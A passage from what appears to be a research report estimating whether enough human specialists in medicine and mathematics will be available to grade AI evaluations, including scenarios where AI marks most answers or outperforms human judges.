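| 10% fewer people in the field | 0.93 | 0.18 | 4.8 | 0.81 |

The number of people in the field matters less than most of the other inputs. Medicine would still have enough graders if the number of doctors fell by 10%, which is more than the fall from subtracting all 86,000 doctors in the AAMC's worst projected shortage from today's total. The frequency of model releases matters much more. With 100 models a year and AI marking half, medicine would run short, but organisers could fix that by persuading 2% of doctors to take part instead of 1%.

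Once AI does 95% of the marking in mathematics, writing items takes the specialists nearly as long as the remaining marking. If the evaluation's useful life then fell to four months, they would spend 450 hours a year writing items, which is more than they have available. Better AI grading would not fix this, so organisers would need items that last longer, or problems that others have already written and a program can check.

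Organisers can also reduce demand. If they asked the specialists to mark only the ten strongest models and had AI do half the marking, the shortage would almost disappear. If models wrote their proofs in Lean, the specialists would only have to check the formal statements.

The calculations leave out human baselines, disputes over answer keys, and the hours that AI developers buy for training data, so the true position could be worse. They also leave out doctors in other countries, which makes medicine's supply look smaller than it is. The share of people willing to grade is the weakest input because nobody has measured it. If only 0.5% of doctors were willing, medicine would have too few graders with AI doing half the marking.

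### If people can no longer judge the hardest outputs

In the third case, AI produces work that almost nobody can assess without its help. Suppose only 1% of the people in each field can still judge answers to the hardest fifth of items. People have to mark all of these answers, because without trustworthy human verdicts an organiser can't tell whether an AI grader is right.

| Hardest fifth of the items | Medicine | Mathematics specialism |
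|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 | 1 |
| Marking hours needed | 30,000 | 600 |
| People who can judge the answers | 10,000 | about 2 |
| Hours available at the earlier rates | 2,000 | about 8 |

Medicine would need 15 times as many grading hours as it has. Higher pay could close the gap if 15% of the doctors who can judge these answers agreed to help. In mathematics, only two people could judge the answers, which is too few for a panel of three. If each had a 20% chance of agreeing, there would be a 64% chance that neither did. Higher pay would make no difference in either field if no one could judge the answers.

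How soon this could happen depends on which capability forecast is right. If AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think it may, many fields could be in this position well before 2036. If the researchers' median forecast of 2047 is closer, only a few fields may be affected by 2036, with research mathematics probably among the first. However, experts who produce worse work than AI may still be able to judge its work. For example, a doctor who would have missed a rare diagnosis may recognise it once a test confirms it.

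Specialists might also save time by ruling only on disputed errors, as in the procedure Marro and colleagues tested. If a fifth of the 50 answers to the hardest mathematics problem led to disputes, and three specialists each spent half an hour on every disputed answer, they would need 15 hours in total instead of 600. The saving depends on AI critics finding the errors and on half an hour being enough for problems this hard. Nobody has tested either condition on proofs beyond the specialists' own ability.
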